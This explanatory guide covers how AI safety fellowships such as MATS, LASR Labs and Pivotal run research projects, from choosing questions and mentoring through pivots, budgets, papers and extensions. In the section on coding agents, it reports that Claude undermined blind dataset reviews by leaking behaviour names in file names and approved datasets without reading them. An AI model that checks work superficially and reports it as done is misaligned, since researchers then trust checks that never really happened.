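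Programmes differ in how long they give fellows to find a question after they arrive. In the Anthropic stream, which MATS called the "megastream" until its summer 2026 round, fellows get about a week to test projects researchers pitch, and they can also pitch their own. In the autumn 2026 round, that week was a tenth of the main phase.

In a week, fellows can discover that a dataset doesn't exist, that a model refuses the task, or that somebody published the same experiment last month, but they can rarely tell that a sound experiment will have a dull result. A researcher who presents well may also attract more fellows than one with a better project. Fellows can guard against this by asking each researcher what result would make them abandon the idea, and by running the quickest experiment that could produce it.

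LASR Labs uses week 0 for both training and selection. Participants practise judging how each candidate project might reduce risk, because LASR reasons that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. LASR prepares the list of projects beforehand, so participants compare a few fairly developed options and have time to read about each one properly, whereas fellows in the Anthropic stream face dozens of pitches. LASR makes the final match, so some participants may spend twelve weeks on a project that was not their first choice.

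Other mentors set the direction before fellows arrive. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors of a stream on scheming (AI systems hiding their real aims from their overseers) set the overall direction but told applicants they did not yet know exactly what the project would look like by September. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, also set the direction for his fellows. He told applicants on his MATS page, *Marius Hobbhahn*, to expect to spend about 20% of their time on conceptual work and 80% building and running experiments, with no side projects.

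Having the mentor assign the question saves the most time, and it suits a mentor who already knows which experiment should come next. Fellows also get better help, because the mentor has thought about the problem for months. But they get less practice at choosing questions, a skill they will need if they want to lead research. If the mentor is wrong about the direction, a newcomer will also find it hard to notice and may hesitate to say so.

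Theory projects usually need a longer search. Demski aims to agree on a topic with each fellow by the second week. According to MATS, another theory mentor, who works on estimating quantities by reasoning about their structure instead of by random sampling, expects to spend the first few weeks finding projects that match fellows' interests. A mathematical question can look promising for days before someone finds that it is trivial or hopeless, and often no quick experiment would reveal this sooner.

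For a newcomer in a twelve-week empirical programme, the best default seems to be for the mentor to offer a short list of questions and the fellow to spend a few days testing them. This saves most of the time that assigning a question would save, and it gives the fellow a real chance to find a fatal flaw. Several MATS mentors already work this way. A fellow who arrives with a strong idea and some evidence for it should be able to skip the list.

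### Which questions fit

A fellow should be able to answer the research question with models, data and software that already exist, so some important questions are unsuitable for a fellowship. In one MATS stream on AI control, applicants benefit from knowing Inspect and ControlArena, two open-source toolkits for running tests on AI systems. A fellow who uses such tools can start experiments in the first week, while one who has to build a testing environment may spend a month on it first.

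Experiments should also finish in hours or a few days. In eight weeks, a fellow can run about forty day-long experiments in sequence, using each result to improve the design of the next. If each experiment takes a week, the fellow can run only eight, and losing two to bugs wastes a quarter of the time. Running experiments in parallel helps only when the fellow already knows which ones to run. Hobbhahn asked for people who enjoy this kind of quick iteration.

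The project needs a baseline, a simple method that any new method has to beat. Nanda warns applicants that using sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts, can waste effort when a simpler method works as well or better. It is best to run the baseline first, because if it solves the problem, the fellow has saved weeks and may have a short, useful paper on how well it works.

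A good question is also worth answering whichever way the result comes out. "Can we build a detector for deceptive models?" is risky, because a failed detector might mean that the task is impossible or that the fellow made a mistake. "Does this published detector still work on models from a different company?" is safer, because either way people learn whether they can rely on the detector more widely. Fellows can test a question before they start by writing an abstract for each possible result, and revising the question if either abstract contains no useful finding.

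None of this guarantees that the answer matters. Google DeepMind's *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* recommends starting from problems that stand directly between current AI and a safe outcome, then measuring progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can measure now in place of a goal they can't measure yet. For example, they might train a model to hide a fact and test whether a method can uncover it, as a stand-in for detecting deception that nobody planted. Proxy tasks make short projects possible, but a method can do well on one and fail at the real goal, so the fellow should write down early how the proxy differs from the goal.

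These criteria exclude slow and open-ended questions, even important ones. They can also lead many fellows to choose the same convenient topics, where they are more likely to be competing with others to publish first.

### From a broad question to a twelve-week project

Megan Kinniment supervised a MATS stream on testing AI models. On MATS's page *Megan Kinniment*, she observed that models seem quite bad at judging the quality of their own solutions. She wondered whether this limits their abilities, and whether a test of such judgment could replace some of the much larger set of tasks that METR, a nonprofit, uses to evaluate models. The following example, with invented numbers, shows one way two fellows could turn this into a project.

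The broad question is whether AI models can accurately assess the quality of their work. Quality is hard to measure for essays or business plans, so the fellows limit the project to programming tasks with automatic tests. They choose 200 existing tasks and three existing models. Each model attempts every task twice, which gives 1,200 attempts. The fellows then give all three models the record of each attempt, without the test results or the name of the model that made it, and have them estimate the probability that the attempt passed.

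The narrower question is whether a model predicts the success of its own attempts as accurately as the success of other models' attempts. The fellows leave out human judges, tasks without automatic tests, and training models to judge better, each of which could be a later paper.

They score the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model passes 60% of its tasks. Predicting 60% every time, without reading the attempts, scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A model that always predicts 100% scores 0.40, which is worse. A second baseline predicts each attempt from how often the other models passed the same task. A model that doesn't beat this baseline may only be recognising which tasks are hard.

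Either result would be useful. If models judge their own attempts well, developers could try using those judgments to decide which work people should check. If models judge their own attempts worse than other models' attempts, developers have a reason to use a different model to check the work. If they are equally poor at both, the problem is probably with judging code in general.

The fellows can detect only fairly large differences. If a model judges pass or fail correctly on 75% of 200 tasks, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. A second attempt at each task narrows the margin somewhat, but 200 new tasks would narrow it more, because two attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Fellows who need to detect a difference of two points should find more tasks before they start.

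Two fellows working 40 hours a week for twelve weeks have 960 hours. The budget below sets aside five hours a week per fellow for meetings and seminars, and keeps 60 hours in reserve. For compute, it assumes one attempt costs $5, each record is 50,000 tokens long (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word), and a model reads a million tokens for $5. Real prices vary widely between models.

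| Weeks | Work | Hours for both fellows | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Read earlier work; try 50 tasks once with each model | 130 | $900 |
| 3–4 | Build the software for the main experiment; write the research plan | 130 | $1,500 |
| 5–7 | Run the main experiment and analyse it | 195 | $7,800 |
| 8–9 | Fix errors and run it again; write a rough draft | 130 | $7,800 |
| 10–12 | Test other explanations; finish the draft and poster | 195 | $2,000 |
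| Throughout | Meetings and seminars | 120 | None |
| Reserve | Illness, bugs and delays | 60 | $28,000 |
| Total | | 960 | $48,000 |

The main experiment costs $7,800, of which $6,000 is for the 1,200 attempts and $1,800 is for reading them. Each of the three models reads every attempt twice, with the question worded differently, to check that the result doesn't depend on the wording. That makes 7,200 readings, or 360 million tokens.

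The $48,000 total comes from the allowance MATS advertises for summer 2027, $24,000 per fellow. For winter 2027, MATS offers technical streams up to $16,000 per fellow per month, so two fellows could have as much as $96,000 over three months. Planning around the smaller figure is safer, and the fellows can ask for more if the early results justify it. The $20,000 of planned work would also have fitted within the summer 2026 allowance of $12,000 per fellow. Time limits this project more than money does, and the spare compute is most useful for repeating experiments that the fellows would otherwise trust after one run.

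The small trial in the first two weeks is meant to find reasons to change the project. If the models pass 95% of the tasks, there are too few failures to predict, and the fellows need harder tasks. This is a risk with older sets of programming tasks, which current models often solve almost completely. If a model gives nearly the same probability for every attempt, the fellows should try another way of asking for it before they run the full experiment. Either problem delays the project by a few days if found in week two, but could delay it by most of a month if found in week seven.

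A mentor who meets the pair for an hour and a half each week gives the project 18 hours in total, or one hour for every 53 that the fellows work. Only three of those hours fall in the first two weeks, when the mentor has the most influence over the question. If the fellows bring the trial's results, two or three possible versions of the question and the pair of abstracts to the second meeting, the mentor can spend it choosing between the versions.

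## Running the weeks and deciding when to change course

Once fellows have a research question, they spend most of the main phase repeating a short cycle. They run an experiment, look at the result, discuss it with the mentor and choose the next experiment. Sometimes the right choice is to narrow the question or abandon it. In a twelve-week programme, the work changes roughly like this:

| Weeks | Main work | Decision at the end |
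|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Quick experiments to learn how the models and data behave | Is there something here to study? |
| 4–5 | A first proper test of the main idea, and the written research plan | Continue, narrow the question or drop it |
| 6–9 | The main experiments, and a rough draft | Which claims does the evidence support? |
| 10–12 | Missing experiments, checks and the poster | What should wait for the extension? |

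### From the first experiments to the poster

Newcomers often expect to begin by testing a hypothesis. Neel Nanda thinks many of them get stuck early because of this, feeling they should have a clear next step before they know enough to have one. *My Research Process* (2025), his series of posts on how he works, sets a separate goal for each stage. While exploring, a researcher only has to gain information. Later the goal is to find enough evidence to believe or reject a particular claim, and finally to explain that claim to other people.

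Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who has mentored at MATS, recommends starting with the quickest way to test an idea. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez starts by typing 10 to 100 messages to several models in a chat window. An afternoon of this can often rule out an idea that would otherwise have taken two weeks of training runs. If the idea looks promising, the next steps are to add worked examples to the prompt, then to generate many answers and keep the best one, and then to train a model on examples. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, comes last because it is slow and needs complicated code. This order suits projects that try to get a model to do something, and it would need changes for interpretability.

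The first stage varies a lot in length. A fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026 estimated that most teams spend two weeks or less looking at one or two projects. That fellow's stream, led by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic, spent about five of the twelve weeks on small experiments before settling on a project. The fellows got more practice at finding ideas, but they had only about seven weeks for everything else.

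Fellows write the research plan near the middle of the program. Ten former fellows graded the plans for the winter 2023–24 cohort, and the median mark was 76 out of 100. In the previous cohort, according to MATS, some fellows neglected the plan because they weren't applying for the extension or already had funding, and some mentors told fellows to put their research first. The extension decision depends partly on the plan, so fellows who want the extension now have good reason to take the plan seriously. Nanda thinks ungraded plans are useful too, because estimating how long each step will take makes a researcher notice unnecessary steps, even though the real work will differ from the plan. He wouldn't usually spend more than a few hours on one.

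For the main experiments, Perez advises keeping frequent runs under about 16 hours, so the fellow can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and spend the day building the next. Using a smaller model helps, as does cutting the test set to 1,000 examples, or at least 300. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about six percentage points with 300 examples and three with 1,000. Small runs can therefore find large effects, but the final runs often need more data.

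Perez allows two to four weeks or more for writing a paper, and the longer end for a first one, because authors usually discover missing experiments as they write. Fellows who want a draft by the end of a twelve-week programme should start it around week nine. A poster takes less work, and fellows can include a result that still needs checking if they label it as such.

### The weekly cycle

Between meetings, a fellow keeps a research log, a document that records each experiment, its plots and the fellow's conclusions. Perez starts the log while the experiments are still running and later uses it in meetings. The fellow from early 2026 regretted not keeping a similar list of mistakes, because they repeated some setup errors several times and each time had to rerun an otherwise sound experiment.

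In that fellow's stream, the week was organized around a Thursday morning meeting. The fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present the past week's experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week. They got precise feedback, but sometimes learned that a full day's work could never have succeeded.

Perez asks for slides with concrete results, a ranked list of proposed next steps, a list of questions, and a rough idea of how long to spend on each point. The ranked list matters most because the fellow has spent all week with the data and the mentor hasn't. The mentor can judge options quickly but would struggle to come up with them. Perez also suggests raising the most important points first, since people tend to spend too long on whatever comes up early.

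Other mentors run meetings differently. In one AI control stream at MATS, the mentor spends an hour with each fellow going through the research log. Arthur Conmy holds an hour-long group meeting and often adds individual ones. Abram Demski offers each fellow a one-hour individual meeting and also runs a two-hour group meeting. The long group meeting makes sense for theory, where people may need to work through an argument together.

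With weekly meetings alone, a fellow who takes a wrong turn on Thursday afternoon may continue until the following Thursday and lose about 40 hours of work. Messages can shorten the delay. Perez asks newer researchers to post an update after each full day of work, saying what they did, what they will do next and what is slowing them down. Each message should include enough detail for a reader who has forgotten the experiment, because a missing detail can add a delay of 12 hours or more while the mentor waits for an answer. Perez sometimes takes up to a week to reply, so fellows can't rely on messages for urgent decisions. They can book an extra meeting instead, and one of Perez's former fellows thought people did this far too rarely.

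Reporting can also become a burden. *What makes for good research managers, mentors and leaders* describes a technical manager in London who asks researchers to write down their goals each morning, report each evening and prepare slides for a weekly meeting. It presents this as an example of well-meaning managers suffocating their staff. A few lines a day seem worthwhile for a newcomer in the first weeks, when wrong turns are most likely. Perez is happy to reduce the updates later in a project, and asks less of experienced people from the start.

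### Why one hour can redirect forty

A mentor's advice in a one-hour weekly meeting can determine how a fellow spends the next forty hours. Suppose a fellow working alone would choose a useful experiment half the time, and the mentor's advice raises this to three-quarters. In this invented example, the meeting saves an average of ten hours of wasted work a week, without the mentor writing any code.

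This is possible because, as Nanda argues, research taste is slow to learn but quick to apply. In the instalment of *My Research Process* on taste, he compares learning it to training a neural network, which needs many examples. A researcher may find out within minutes whether code works, and within hours or days whether an experiment was well designed. But a fellow may get only one lesson in choosing a question during a fellowship, while Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows and has seen the results of many of their choices.

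Fellows can learn from the mentor's decisions as well as from their own results. Nanda suggests they predict the mentor's answer before asking a question and, if they were wrong, work out why. He also recommends repeating the mentor's reasoning back in different words, which often exposes a misunderstanding. Fellows who only follow instructions may finish the same paper but will find it harder to choose their next project.

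A mentor's judgment has limits, though. Nanda tells researchers to depart from a mentor's advice when they have good reason to, because they know far more than the mentor about their own problem. Mentors also depend on what fellows show them. If a fellow shows only the average score over 1,000 answers, the mentor has little chance of noticing that the model was doing the wrong task.

### What research managers add

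Research managers give fellows a second regular meeting, usually about 30 minutes a week. In *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes, a research manager in London in 2025, describes using these meetings to discuss recent results, set goals for the week and work out what the fellow needed from the mentor. In *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months at MATS*, another research manager puts the default mentor meeting at 30 minutes, half the minimum that MATS quotes to applicants. The research manager's own meetings with fellows can cover anything from conflicts between teammates to sleep.

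Holmes found that a research manager can often help without understanding the technical work in depth. Asking a fellow what they are unsure about, or why one task should come before another, may be enough to expose a weak plan. But Holmes also had to make a conscious effort to push back. A manager who offers plenty of support but little criticism early in a project can leave a fellow running experiments they learn nothing from.

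The main survey figures on research management come from MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort. The median fellow said research management had helped them accomplish 10% more and gain 10 productive hours. These answers are hard to reconcile, since 10 hours was only about 2.5% of a fellow's working time in the ten-week main phase. A fellow who avoided a useless experiment could have accomplished more without gaining hours, but fellows may also have been guessing. They couldn't know how their projects would have gone without a research manager, and the survey had no comparison group.

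The summer 2023 cohort had an older system, in which fellows could choose to book sessions with support staff. Those who did reported a median gain of eight productive hours over eight weeks. That is about one hour a week, the same as for the typical user of the newer system. But the fellows who booked sessions in the summer may have been the ones who needed them most, so the newer system may still be better.

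Support staff at MATS used to keep what fellows told them confidential from mentors. Under the newer system, research managers can share summaries with mentors if the fellow consents, so that mentors learn about obstacles sooner. But mentors help decide who gets an extension, so a nervous fellow may now be more careful about what they tell a research manager.

Evidence since then is mostly anecdotal. The fellow from early 2026 found research managers surprisingly helpful and thought of them as life coaches who specialise in research. MATS's job description, *Research Manager*, also lists giving feedback on papers and sometimes joining a research team in a supporting role. Those tasks take more research experience, and in the 2023–24 survey, 40% of the mentors with a research manager had wanted theirs to have more.

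### When to continue, narrow or drop the question

Nanda asks how a researcher could find out as quickly as possible that a direction won't work. The best early experiment tests the assumption that everything else depends on, even if the test is crude. He prefers several quick experiments from different angles to one large one. But a fellow who changes direction every week never explores anything properly.

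Each change also leaves less time for the main experiments. Suppose a new question takes two weeks to explore, and the last three weeks go on final checks, writing and the poster. In a twelve-week programme, a fellow who starts again at the end of week three has four weeks for the main experiments. Starting again at the end of week five leaves two weeks, and at the end of week seven it leaves none. In a ten-week programme, starting again at the end of week five already leaves none, and that is about when MATS asks for the research plan. Fellows in a ten-week round should settle any serious doubts before they write the plan, unless they are willing to present early results and rely on getting an extension.

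After the middle of the programme, narrowing the question is usually better than replacing it. In the earlier example, two fellows test whether models can predict which attempts at programming tasks passed. Suppose that in week five, the models' predictions are no better than a baseline that uses only how often other models passed the same task. Rerunning the experiment wouldn't show whether the models are judging the code at all, but the fellows don't need to abandon the project.

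The fellows could answer their question by narrowing the paper to tasks that the other models passed half the time. The baseline predicts 50% on those tasks, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, so a model that scores clearly below 0.25 must be getting some information from the attempt itself. If only 60 of the 200 tasks qualify, the margin of error on the models' accuracy rises from about six percentage points to about eleven, so the fellows should spend the next week finding more such tasks.

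Dropping a question makes sense when the idea has failed the quickest fair test, the mentor can't suggest a different test that would change anyone's mind, and a negative result would interest nobody. Perez treats switching as normal once a project reaches diminishing returns, and warns that people come to believe their current direction is the only one available. It helps to write down in advance which result would count as failure, because fellows find it easier to set a fair standard before they have worked on the idea for a month.

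In the summer 2023 MATS programme, a few mentors encouraged fellows to change direction often to develop their research taste, and put less weight on producing a paper. More fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a research career at the end of the programme than at the start. The number fell in the next cohort, and MATS suggested this was because fellows had concentrated on a publishable project instead of pivoting. Other differences between the cohorts could explain the change, but a trade-off between pivoting often and producing a paper is plausible. A mentor and fellow should agree in the first week whether they care more about the paper or about practice in choosing questions.

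### How projects go wrong

Fellows often pivot late because they are attached to their idea. Nanda finds that people usually develop strong convictions about research well before good judgment, and that many of the people he mentors start out too attached to flawed ideas. He recommends a weekly review with questions such as what has taken the most time, what is blocking progress and what the researcher is still confused about. A blocker that appears in two consecutive reviews is worth discussing properly with the mentor, as is a next step that the fellow would take regardless of what the last experiment showed.

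Fellows can spend weeks on infrastructure without planning to. The fellow from early 2026 had never used a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI experiments, and went through several setups, each of which seemed fast until they found a better one. After summer 2023, MATS acknowledged that fellows had lacked dependable help with debugging and learning new tools, since support staff didn't offer it and mentors only sometimes did. About half of the fellows said their mentor discussed only the high-level side of the project.

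A fellow who has plenty of code but not even a crude result by the end of week two should ask to copy a colleague's setup. They should still avoid writing sloppy code, because bugs take time to fix later. Perez generally favours speed, and improves code or tools only when their poor quality is clearly slowing the project down.

Mentors can also be hard to reach. Most have full-time jobs, and the fellow from early 2026 learned to answer their messages immediately, while they still had time to reply. A fellow who has spent two weeks making important decisions without hearing from the mentor should ask the research manager to step in. Co-mentors and other fellows can help in the meantime, though they may not have the authority to approve a change of research question.

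Compute costs can rise quickly. In early 2026, MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week, and one fellow and their teammate asked for another $3,000. A few people in the same cohort who used reinforcement learning each spent more than $40,000 over three months, over three times the standard budget. MATS has since raised its allowances, but a badly configured run still wastes days as well as money. Fellows can catch an overrun early by comparing the share of the budget they have spent with the share of planned experiments they have finished each week.

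Perez tells junior researchers that they are almost never scooped, because other people's work usually turns out to be less similar than it first looks. But the fellow from early 2026 twice avoided a dead end only because someone mentioned over dinner that another group was already pursuing the idea. Perez's advice helps someone who panics at a similar title, but it is less useful in week two, when asking around takes little effort.

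The same fellow advised newcomers not to apply for jobs during the main phase, because interviews and preparation take so much time away from research and a strong reference from the mentor would help more. But a fellow who doesn't expect an extension, or who needs a visa or income soon, may have to start applying earlier. They can protect their research time by telling the mentor and setting aside fixed hours for applications.

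Many fellows respond to these pressures by working longer. The same account describes most fellows working 10 to 12 hours a day on weekdays, sometimes 14, with more at weekends. The author found this surprisingly sustainable, since MATS handled meals and most other chores. A reader objected that people who work this way for too long may lose the ability to judge whether their project is worth doing. Perez, who also thinks hard work pays off, advises researchers to increase their hours over months or years and only when it feels comfortable, but a twelve-week programme is too short for that. After the winter 2023–24 programme, only 8 of 56 fellows told MATS they had worked too much, but people who enjoy long hours can still make worse decisions because of them.

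### How coding agents change the schedule

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, now let fellows build experiments faster. Suppose an experiment once took two days to code, a night to run and half a day to check. A fellow would finish two a week and spend a fifth of the working week checking results. If an agent cuts the coding to half a day, the fellow can finish five a week but spends half the week checking. A mentor with an hour a week then has 12 minutes for each experiment instead of 30, so the fellow has to decide which results the mentor needs to see.

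Fellows can also delegate the checking, with some risk. The fellow from early 2026 asked Claude to arrange blind reviews of two datasets, in which other AI agents had to guess what behaviour the examples showed. Claude often put the name of the behaviour in the file name. It also approved datasets after searching for likely words without reading the answers. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a fellow won't know without looking. The fellow's remedy was a small script that made the training examples easier to read before they were used. A fellow who reads examples every week can also put a few randomly chosen ones in the slides, so that the mentor sees what the model wrote.

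## Writing the paper and using the extension

By about week nine of a twelve-week programme, a fellow usually has some results and needs to decide what to do with them. They can write a blog post and stop there, post a preprint, submit a short paper to a workshop, or keep working towards a main conference. One project can go through several of these in turn, such as a four-page workshop paper followed by a full conference paper six months later.

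Whether to write a full paper depends mostly on what the fellow has learned. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (Nanda, 2025) suggests that researchers list everything they learned from the project, show the list to someone else, and ask how comfortable they would be defending each item. Nanda thinks a good paper makes one to three specific claims that fit together, and that a single well-supported claim can be enough. A fellow who has only tentative evidence should write something shorter or run more experiments.

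### Blog post, preprint, workshop or conference

A blog post takes the least time and suits results that don't yet support a claim. It can also include what papers usually leave out, such as how the fellow got a method to work, what they misunderstood for weeks, and hunches they can't fully defend. Nanda likes to put this material in an appendix or a companion post. In an earlier round, LASR Labs asked its teams for both a paper and a post.

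Theory projects may not produce a paper in three months. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a small programme in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they behave. Its four fellows worked about 1,000 hours in total, roughly as many as two full-time MATS fellows work in twelve weeks. They published four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers.

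The programme's leader thought that the fellows had spent most of the three months learning the field and that papers without real results would mostly waste readers' time. The leader also accepted that aiming harder for papers might have produced more results. The leader extended the fellowship by four months.

A blog post does little for a fellow who needs a publication record. After the main phase of MATS's winter 2023–24 program, more than 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment.

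A preprint suits finished work that conference reviewers may undervalue. Nanda considers careful replications and negative results valuable, but finds that many reviewers don't count them as new. Because a preprint has no outside deadline, the fellow can also wait to post it until the checks are done.

Fellows who also want a conference paper can follow Nanda's advice to the people he mentors, which is to spend most of the project doing the best science they can and adapt the paper to reviewers' tastes only near the end. Before posting the preprint, they undo any of those changes that made the paper worse.

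Workshops accept less complete work than conferences do. *Right Questions* (Irpan, 2016) describes giving up on an ICLR submission a week before the deadline, because the paper would have been disappointing even if a final rush had gone well. A NeurIPS workshop then extended its deadline by a week. Its page limit was four instead of eight, and it was more likely to accept preliminary results. Irpan still thought the odds were low, even with another week of late nights.

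Fellows may still be able to submit a workshop paper to a conference later. The call for papers *CFP ARLET Workshop NeurIPS* (Freihaut, 2025) welcomed papers also submitted elsewhere, because the workshop had no proceedings (an official published volume of its papers). The workshop also had a track for ideas and open problems. Other workshops do publish proceedings, so fellows should check the rules before submitting.

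A main conference paper helps a CV most, but it needs the most evidence, and the decision takes months. Nanda thinks that, in AI safety, doing work that other researchers respect matters more than getting into conferences. He makes a partial exception for newcomers, because their first one or two first-author papers at a top conference could noticeably help their careers.

The times below are for a first-time author working full-time on the writing. Those for blog posts and workshop papers are rough estimates.

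| Form | When it fits | Time to reserve for writing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post | Early, negative or theoretical results; useful practical lessons | 2 to 5 days | Counts for little as a publication |
| Preprint | A complete result, especially a replication or negative finding | 2 to 4 weeks | No outside check before release |
| Workshop paper | One interesting result that needs more support | 1 to 2 weeks | Light review |
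| Conference paper | One to three claims with strong evidence | About 4 weeks | Long wait and frequent rejection |

### When to stop experimenting and write

Nanda recommends switching from research to writing a month before a conference deadline, which is near the upper end of Ethan Perez's range of two to four weeks. Each MATS round ends four to seven weeks before a major deadline, so the switch should come around the end of the main phase.

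The cohort that finished on 4 December 2026 has an ICML deadline of 22 January, so fellows should begin writing around 22 December, within days of the extension starting. If the NeurIPS deadline again falls in early May, fellows in the winter 2027 round who aim for it would need to switch to writing in the last week of the main phase. In both rounds, fellows who plan to run their main experiments during the extension should aim for a later conference.

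Fellows should check their results before they start writing. Nanda advises verifying at least three-quarters of the experiments that a paper mentions, and repeating the most important ones using a different method where possible. He also distrusts exploratory findings with a p-value above 0.001. The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. He cites a study of 103 attempts to repeat psychology findings, in which 74% of the findings with p-values of 0.005 or less held up, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

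Meeting Nanda's standard can take a lot more data. Suppose the two fellows in the earlier example, who test whether models judge their own code as accurately as other models' code, find a difference with a p-value of 0.03 across 200 tasks. That result is 2.17 standard errors from zero, while a p-value of 0.001 requires 3.29. The number of standard errors grows with the square root of the number of tasks, so they would need about 200 × (3.29 ÷ 2.17)² ≈ 460 tasks, even if the true difference is as large as the one they measured.

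In week ten, the pair probably can't find and run 260 more tasks and also write a good paper. They could report the difference as tentative at a workshop, then run the remaining tasks during an extension. By the end of a project, researchers tend to know which experiment would best test their claim, and Nanda recommends going back to run it if time allows.

The order of writing matters too, because the mentor has little time. Nanda starts with a short list of claims and the evidence for each, expands it into an outline of the introduction and then of the whole paper, and only then writes prose. He finds it much quicker to comment on an outline than on eight dense pages. A fellow who shows the mentor the claims in week nine and the outline in week ten can still change the argument. If the mentor sees nothing until a full draft in week twelve, there may be time only to correct sentences.

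### The spring 2024 extension

The fullest account of what fellows do after the main phase is MATS's retrospective on the extension it ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024, after a ten-week main phase. Fifty fellows applied and MATS accepted 36 (72%), up from 26 in the previous extension. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement and a research plan that former fellows and other reviewers judged good. They also had to find their own funding, usually from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports individual researchers.

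Nearly all of them wanted to continue because they were excited about their research. They were making progress but were still far from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only part of MATS in which they produced work that outsiders could judge.

About 45% of the fellows worked from a shared office in London, 11% from one in Berkeley and the rest remotely. Research managers became more useful because there were fewer events and mentors were less involved. The managers in London met fellows weekly and helped with conference papers. Nobody left early, although some fellows struggled with motivation and some felt isolated. Former fellows advised later ones to plan for a mentor who might be much less available.

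MATS reports that about 75% of the fellows finished and published their research in some form, such as a paper, blog post or codebase. It also reports a figure of 57%, but defines it in two ways. In the summary, it is the share of those who published whose work was accepted by a conference, while in the main text it is the share of the whole cohort who published a peer-reviewed paper. For 36 fellows, the first definition gives about 15 people and the second about 21.

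MATS received 16 survey replies at the end of the extension, mostly from people in London, and 18 about five months later. If the publication figures come from the 18 later replies, then 14 people may have published (78%) and 8 of those 14 may have got into a conference (57%), which is close to the summary's version. The 57% can't be a share of all 18, because no whole number out of 18 gives that percentage. But MATS may have counted papers in some other way, so this is only a guess.

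The small number of survey replies is a bigger problem than the ambiguity, because fellows with a finished paper may have been more likely to reply. If 14 of the 18 who replied had published, the share of all fellows who published could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the others had, to 89%, if all of them had.

Even with four more months, fellows were evenly split between those who produced less than they had aimed for, those who met their goals and those who exceeded them. Some of the lost time was avoidable. In one case, new fellows set out to extend the research of an earlier fellow they didn't know, and MATS thinks an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

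The retrospective is good evidence that fellows needed more than ten weeks, at least by their own account. It can't show how many papers resulted from the extension, because MATS picked people with endorsed projects and there was no comparison group. Some of them might have finished their papers in the evenings without the extension.

### How many fellows continue now

MATS has since lengthened the extension from four months to at least six and now arranges the funding, so fellows no longer have to persuade an outside funder. According to MATS, fellows in the Anthropic stream who continue into the extension usually finish with a paper as first or co-first author.

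MATS (2026), a January post for applicants, reports that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension. If they all stay for six months, the extension accounts for 62% of all fellow time with a twelve-week main phase and 66% with a ten-week one. The first figure is close to MATS's own estimate of about 60%.

MATS advertises some extension rates as a share of applicants and another as a share of all fellows. Its *Frequently asked questions* gives a rate of 80% of applicants, and the call for winter 2027 gives more than 80% of applicants. The autumn 2026 call says that over 80% of fellows receive an extension, so the denominator would include fellows who never applied. If 75% of a cohort continue and MATS accepts 80% of applicants, about 94% of the cohort must have applied.

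Pivotal's figures have a similar problem. Some programme descriptions say that about 70% of recent fellows received extensions of up to six months. Harvard FAS career services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow* says instead that 70% of those who applied received them. For the following cohort, Pivotal reported accepting about 90% of extension applicants and called extensions a substantial part of what the fellowship offers. Ogar (2026) puts the share of applicants accepted at 70% to 90% over recent cohorts. The share of all fellows who continue must be somewhat lower, unless everyone applies.

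Fellows don't spend all of the extension on research either. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (Kane, 2026), the fellow from early 2026 calls the extension the perfect time to look for a job. MATS encourages this and is happy for people to leave early for full-time work. Kane also thinks the funding gives fellows time to choose carefully, when they might otherwise take the first well-paid job that makes AI more capable instead of safer. This may be a good use of the funding, but it means fellows can spend much less than six months of a six-month extension working on a paper.

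### Finishing inside the main phase

LASR Labs teams, by contrast, submit their papers before they disband. The organisation advertises a programme "structured end to end around getting [a paper] written and submitted", and says a full-time team of three or four can reach a level of rigour that would otherwise be hard to achieve.

A preprint is enough to meet the deadline, so a team with a weak result can still post it, while a team with a strong one can try a conference. Every participant therefore leaves with a public paper, though the quality can vary a lot. LASR's best recent papers were accepted to the main NeurIPS conference in 2025, so thirteen weeks of teamwork can sometimes produce a paper good enough for that conference.

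A MATS fellow who gets a surprising result in week eleven can run another month of experiments. A LASR team has to leave those experiments out or do them unpaid after the programme. Many LASR alumni have continued to work with their supervisors, which may include finishing such work.

Pivotal used to be closer to MATS. If 70% of its fellows had stayed for a full six months after the nine-week main phase, about two-thirds of all fellow time would have fallen in the extension. With the fifteen-week main phase that begins in January 2027, the same extension would account for about 55%. Fellows will have more time to finish before the extension decision, which should help those who don't continue.

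No study cited here compares finishing inside the main phase with using an extension for similar people and projects. Finishing inside the main phase seems better for an empirical question that a team can divide among its members, and for people who have to return to a job or degree. An extension suits a fellow who works alone, a theory project, or a result that needs to be repeated on a much larger scale.

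### Whether an extendable deadline still works

An end date forces people to cut a project down only if running over has consequences for them. A MATS fellow who wants to add another dataset in week eight knows that about four in five applicants get an extension, so the pressure to leave it out is fairly weak. The spring 2024 fellows' unfinished results could reflect this, but a shortage of time explains them just as well, since those fellows had only ten weeks and needed outside funding to continue.

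The end of the main phase still works as a checkpoint, because fellows have to earn the extension. It is unclear how well this decision identifies the best projects. An unsigned analysis of MATS selection found only a weak correlation between reviewers' scores for research plans and mentors' ratings of the same fellows, and the correlation weakened over successive cohorts. The scores and ratings may measure different things. But when most applicants pass, the process probably does more to stop projects in serious trouble than to rank the rest.

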